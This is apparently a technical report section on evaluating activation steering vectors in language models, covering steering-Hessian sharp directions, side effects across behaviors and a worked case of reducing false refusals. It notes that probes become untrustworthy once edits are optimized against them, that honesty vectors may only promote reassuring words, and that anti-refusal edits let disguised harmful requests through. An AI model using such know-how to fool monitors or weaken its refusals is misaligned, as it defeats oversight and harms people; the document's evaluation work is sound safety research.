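Whether a steering direction is a model feature matters a great deal for some purposes, but a developer who wants a model to flatter its users less may not care. Developers and researchers use steering directions in three ways, and each requires different evidence.

- Changing behavior: the edit has to work reliably on the inputs the model will receive, without damaging much else. Of the four claims of variation, use, tracking and selectivity, only selectivity is necessary.
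- Monitoring: the score v̂·h has to pass the reading test, which requires variation and tracking.
- Explaining: a researcher who says that a model refuses because of a certain direction needs variation, tracking and use.

A steering vector can be useful for one purpose and useless for others. For example, the reward-trained vector for "To" improves Qwen's mathematics but cannot be used to detect or explain the model's reasoning.

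An edit that nobody can explain is acceptable if ordinary testing can cover its failures. The vector for "To" meets this condition because anyone can check the answers, new problems resemble the test problems, and removing the vector restores the original model. An unexplained edit is no longer acceptable when the argument for safety goes beyond what the tests covered. For example, a developer might claim that an edit will prevent deception in untested situations because it acts on the model's representation of deception. This is a claim about mechanism, so the developer needs evidence that the edit works that way. The same applies to a developer who adds an honesty vector, gets reassuring answers and concludes that the model has nothing to hide. If the vector only promotes reassuring words, the answers don't support that conclusion.

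Monitoring can use a different direction from steering, and there are reasons to prefer this. Adding αv shifts v̂·h by α‖v‖ on every input at that layer, so an alarm with a fixed threshold would go off too often if α is positive and too rarely if α is negative. At later layers, the reading may change by a different amount on each input. A probe's readings also become less trustworthy once someone has optimized an edit or a model against it.

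### Sensitivity to small changes in the vector

Even steering vectors made without training can be unreliable, and *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It found that how much a slight change to the steering vector affects the model's output depends heavily on the direction of the change.

They measure behavior with a loss on one word,

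L(v) = average over prompts x of −log p(y | x; h + αv)

where y is a word that would begin the desired response, such as "Great" for positive sentiment or "I" for refusal. The steering Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v. For a small change δ,

L(v + δ) ≈ L(v) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one of them. Azizi and colleagues call the directions with the largest absolute eigenvalues sharp and those with the smallest flat.

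For a state of 4,096 numbers, H has almost 17 million entries, so computing all of it would be impractical. The researchers instead compute its product with a direction u from two gradients:

Hu ≈ [∇L(v + εu) − ∇L(v − εu)] / 2ε

Lanczos iteration, a standard procedure, repeats this 40 times to approximate the largest and smallest eigenvalues. With 12 prompts, the calculation takes about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics card. The largest eigenvalue was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest, depending on the model, task and layer. These ratios are imprecise, because using more iterations roughly doubled the ratio in one check.

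A small part of the vector can dominate when curvatures differ this much. Write v as a sum of eigenvectors eᵢ with coefficients cᵢ. The curvature along v then depends on

vᵀHv = Σ λᵢcᵢ²

where λᵢ is the eigenvalue for eᵢ. Suppose v has length 10, with a component of 2 along a sharp direction whose eigenvalue is 1 and a component of 9.8 along flatter directions whose eigenvalues are 0.01. The sharp component has 4% of the squared length but contributes 4 of the total 4.96, or 81%. Removing it shortens the vector by 2% and rotates it by 11 degrees.

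The difference-of-means vectors in the study had 1% to 5% of their squared length in the 15 sharpest directions. To remove this part, Azizi and colleagues subtract the vector's component along each of those directions:

v_cleaned = v − Σ (eᵢ·v)eᵢ

### Evidence that the sharp part does harm

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers each, for a total of 36 conditions. When they steered with only the sharp part of the vector, behavior went the wrong way on 53% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the condition.

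That result is weaker than it looks because, in most conditions, random directions also gave the wrong result on 60% to 86% of inputs. Random directions should not consistently favor the wrong word, so rates this high suggest a bias in the paper's measure, which compares the probabilities of a desired and an undesired word in the steered model. Some models may have given the undesired word a higher probability before steering. In 4 of 12 combinations of model and task, even the flat part of the vector gave the wrong result on more than half of the inputs at the best layer for that combination. The sharp part clearly did worse than chance only where its rate of wrong results was close to 100%, as for refusal in Llama.

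The researchers also rescaled the sharp part before testing it. If they scaled it to the length of the full vector, it became about 4.5 to 10 times as long as it was within that vector. The test therefore shows the effect of the rescaled part, which may differ from its effect as a small component of the full vector.

Removing the sharp part gives better evidence because the rest of the vector keeps its natural length. Azizi and colleagues generated 50 responses in each of 25 conditions covering sentiment, sycophancy and refusal, and the cleaned vector did better than the original in every condition. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests when steered with a vector meant to strengthen refusal. For Mistral, the figures are for one layer, and a language model graded the responses because keyword matching had missed many refusals.

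| Model | No steering | Difference of means | Sharp part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 68% | 88% |

In Qwen, removing only the sharpest direction raised refusals from 44% to 90%. Even without optimization, a vector computed from examples of refusal could cut refusals by half. A difference of means is therefore not a safe default, and a developer should test it for the same faults as a trained vector.

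An edit can do better than the original vector without improving on no steering. For sycophancy in Llama at layer 14, removing five directions only brought honesty back to its unsteered level, and removing 25 made it worse than with the original vector. Steering for refusal also made Qwen refuse more harmless prompts. On 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it refused 4% without steering, 16% with the difference of means and 11% with the cleaned vector. That test used a steering strength of 1, while the refusal rates in the table come from a strength of 5, so the two results are for different edits.

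A loss based on one word is a crude measure of behavior. "I" can begin either "I can't help with that" or "I'd be happy to help", and some of the compliant answers that Azizi and colleagues print do start with "I". The refusal Hessian therefore measures sensitivity to a word as much as to the decision to refuse. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with six to eight words for each side. The two sets of sharp directions partly overlapped, with a cosine of 0.61 between the subspaces, and the cleaned vectors performed similarly. However, they did this only for sycophancy, where the choice of word is less ambiguous, and at only one layer of Llama. The Hessian also describes the loss near a strength of 1, while the generation tests used strengths of 3 to 5.

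### Why the method may not suit trained vectors

Azizi and colleagues say that the method applies to any steering vector, including optimized ones, but they tested it only on differences of means and on the refusal direction from Andy Arditi and colleagues. One reason for caution is that curvature doesn't measure whether a direction shifts a logit the same way on every prompt. The main term of H is the average of JᵀCJ, where J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the state and C is the covariance matrix of the next-token probabilities. Along a direction e, this term is the variance of the logit changes Je, so it stays the same if they all reverse sign. Suppose one direction raises the target word's logit by 2 on every prompt, and another raises it by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest. If the probabilities are the same, both directions have the same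 curvature, though only the first is a reliable control.

A trained vector tends to point along the average gradient, where the model responds strongly and consistently. That direction may well be sharp, and removing it could eliminate the intended effect. After removing any component from a trained vector, a developer should measure the target behavior again, both on each prompt and on average.

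The researchers also propose auditing a new vector by measuring the sharp share of its squared length. In both models tested, Arditi and colleagues' direction had a sharp share about half that of the difference-of-means vector, and it reached 100% refusal without any correction. Two models are too few to establish a threshold. The measure also isn't very stable, as the paper reports both 0.98% and 4.61% for Qwen's refusal vector at layer 10, in different comparisons. A small sharp share also doesn't make an edit harmless. The cleaned vectors had a stronger effect than the originals both when added and when subtracted, which makes them more effective controls but not inherently safer.

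### Side effects across many behaviors

An edit can reliably change its target behavior and still change others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects for 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness, initiative and refusal, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each behavior and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed their target. They then steered with each vector on up to 96 prompts at five strengths, and a language model graded every response on all 67 behaviors.

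Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 for each vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, measured across the range of strengths that left the text intact. Random directions changed the grades by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects come from the particular vectors rather than from disturbing the model in general. Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. In the smaller Gemma model, the vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while the one for detecting harmful intent changed 9.

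Comparing vectors predicts these effects poorly. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation. Vectors more similar to the refusal direction also didn't tend to increase refusal more, so a low cosine with that direction isn't evidence that an edit is safe.

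Ong and colleagues predict side effects from unsteered text instead. They fit a matrix W that predicts the state at a later layer from the state at the edited layer, and a probe rⱼ that reads behavior j at the later layer. The predicted effect of vector vᵢ on behavior j is

rⱼ·(Wvᵢ)

Among the largest tenth of predicted effects, the predicted sign was right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 between repeated measurements. The predictions are good enough to decide which behaviors to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

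The predictions would probably be worse for trained vectors, which the study didn't include. W comes from natural states, so it contains little information about directions along which those states hardly vary. If much of a trained vector's effect comes from such a dormant direction, the method could miss it. The grades also need some caution because, although a second language model agreed closely with the first, human raters reproduced its ordering on only four of the fifteen behaviors they checked.

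Steering can also make responses less useful overall. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors using differences of means. Average relevance was 44.0 out of 100, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that received the same goals as instructions. Coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. They found no relation between steering success and how well the positive and negative examples separated (correlation −0.045). Bhattarai and Alhanai had found a strong relation for multiple-choice answers, but a developer shouldn't assume that clean separation will also lead to good written responses.

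### Trained and untrained methods on the same tests

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using the AxBench task with 500 concepts. They measured eleven side effects, including changes in relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals, and averaged them on a common scale. Trained interventions generally had smaller side effects than untrained ones for the same amount of concept expression. No steering method did better overall than a written instruction, because every method that expressed the concept more strongly also had larger average side effects.

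The results below are for the 2-billion-parameter model. ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer toward it. The table shows how much each method, at its best overall steering strength, changes AxBench's three grades (0 to 2) compared with the unsteered model.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
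|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Likelihood training | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

ReFT-r1 increased concept expression more than twice as much as the difference of means did, with similar side effects. For all four vectors, the increase was nearly the same in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but the side effects were larger outside English. A developer who tested only the target behavior in the new languages would have missed the larger side effects.

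This task requires some loss of relevance because the model has to bring up an unrelated subject. The average also hides differences between side effects, since methods that did well on most measures didn't necessarily do well on false refusals. General benchmarks are no substitute for checking each side effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering weakened the models' safety while scores on two general benchmarks typically changed by less than 5%.

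Long answers are a harder test than multiple choice. Bao and colleagues measured how trained concept vectors affected three models' accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Adding a vector at every token lowered accuracy by 68 to 90 percentage points, and in the largest model it fell from 97% to about 7%. Vectors trained to act on only four prompt tokens lowered it by 18 to 29 points, and a written instruction lowered it by about 4 to 18. However, the vectors added at every token worked better than the alternatives when the prompt told the model to avoid the concept. A control that is hard to override may therefore reduce accuracy more in ordinary use.

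### A worked case: fewer refusals of harmless requests

Suppose a developer trains a vector to stop a model from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Because the goal is to change behavior, the vector doesn't have to be a model feature, but it must not affect the model's refusal of harmful requests.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested edits of this kind and distinguished three types of specificity. General specificity means that the edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behavior, in this case the refusal of harmful requests. Robust specificity means that it also preserves this related behavior when the inputs change, which they tested using harmful requests in disguised wording.

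The comparison covered five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. All five were designed to preserve genuine refusals. Partial orthogonalization takes the difference-of-means direction for false refusals, removes its overlap with the direction for genuine refusals, and deletes what remains from the model's state. The other four methods each add a vector made using examples of genuine refusals. The table gives the average change over the four models, in percentage points.

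| Method | Harmless requests answered, familiar set | Harmless requests answered, new set | Safety on openly harmful requests | Safety on disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | +17 | +25 | −3 | −19 |
| Partial orthogonalization | +13 | +35 | +2 | −14 |
| Probe | +15 | +28 | −4 | −16 |
| Likelihood training | +10 | −1 | +2 | −12 |
| ReFT-r1 | +15 | +21 | −2 | −17 |

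The edits appear to reduce safety very little on openly harmful requests, but on disguised ones safety fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model. Training on the output gave no clear advantage here, unlike in Yang and colleagues' comparison. The likelihood-trained vectors reduced safety on disguised requests the least, but they also reduced false refusals the least.

A simple example shows why this happens. Suppose the model refuses whenever an internal score exceeds a threshold. Openly harmful requests exceed it by 5, harmless ones that sound dangerous by 1, and disguised harmful ones by 0.5 to 3. An edit that lowers every score by 1.5 lets the model answer the harmless requests and still refuse the openly harmful ones, but it also lets some disguised requests through. Changing the edit's strength doesn't help, because subtracting the same amount from every score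 leaves their order unchanged. Consistent with this, Goyal and Daumé found that disguised harmful requests lay close to harmless ones in the models' internal states. The backdoor experiment showed that a fixed vector's effects can depend on the input, so better training might avoid the problem, although these methods didn't.

The developer could test the new vector as follows.

1. Set the limits before looking at any results. For example, the edit might have to raise useful answers to harmless requests by at least 10 points on two separate sets, and lower safety by no more than 2 points on any set of harmful requests.
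2. Choose the strength on separate data, then keep it fixed. Check somewhat lower and higher strengths too, since an edit that works only at one exact value is fragile.
3. Count useful answers to the harmless requests, and not merely the absence of a refusal phrase. Goyal and Daumé's compliance rate counts any response that doesn't look like a refusal, so incoherent text can count as a success.
4. Measure safety on openly harmful requests and on several kinds of changed input, including other languages, long conversations and disguised wording. Some of these should be absent from the training data.
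5. Measure fluency, relevance, knowledge and long-form mathematics, and grade ordinary responses on a broad list of behaviors, as Ong and colleagues did.
6. Run the original and edited models on the same requests, and count changes in both directions. A net change of zero can hide 20 requests that the model newly refuses and 20 that it newly answers.

The number of requests limits what the results can show. If none of 500 harmful requests gets a harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Variations on one request are also not independent. Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 disguised prompts combine 100 requests with 25 kinds of wording, so the margin of error has to account for both the number of requests and the number of wordings.

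The optimized edit should first beat a written instruction to answer harmless requests, and then a difference of means. The developer should compare them at strengths that produce the same gain in useful answers, because a weaker edit will nearly always look safer. The controls from the reading test are useful here too. Random vectors show which effects any disturbance of that size would cause, and vectors trained toward unrelated behavior show which effects come from the training method.

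The developer should reject the vector if it breaks any limit, or if a written instruction achieves the same gain with less harm. Under the example limits, all 20 of Goyal and Daumé's edits would fail. If the safety limit were relaxed to 5 points, only the likelihood-trained vector for Qwen2.5-7B would pass on both kinds of harmful request. But that vector lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 29 points and made the model answer slightly fewer harmless requests in the new set.

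Passing the tests would justify using the edit on similar inputs. The developer would also need the evidence listed under "explaining" in the table below to claim that the vector removes "excessive caution" and that the model will therefore still refuse harmful requests under any new disguise.

### Which tests matter for which use

| Test | Changing behavior | Monitoring | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
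| Compare the effect with that of copying the whole state | Optional | Not needed | Necessary where suitable input pairs exist |
| Clamp later neurons to their natural ranges | Useful as a warning about untested inputs | Not needed | Necessary, but passing rules out only some hidden pathways |
| Compare training runs and methods | Useful for choosing a vector | Optional | Useful, but agreement can come from a shared shortcut |
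| Check whether the score predicts the concept in several contexts | Not needed | Necessary | Necessary |
| Trace the effect to words, and change which words express the concept | Useful for finding narrow shortcuts | Optional | Necessary |
| Compare the steering circuit with the circuit for ordinary inputs | Not needed | Not needed | Among the strongest evidence available |
| Test behavior the vector was not trained to produce | Necessary as a check for unwanted effects | Not needed | Useful if the new task requires different words |
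| Measure the effect on each prompt and the sensitivity to small changes | Per-prompt effects necessary, steering Hessian optional | Not needed | Optional |
| Measure side effects against a written instruction and control vectors | Necessary | Not needed if nobody steers with the direction | Optional |
| Repeat the safety measurements on changed inputs | Necessary | Necessary for the accuracy of the score | Useful |
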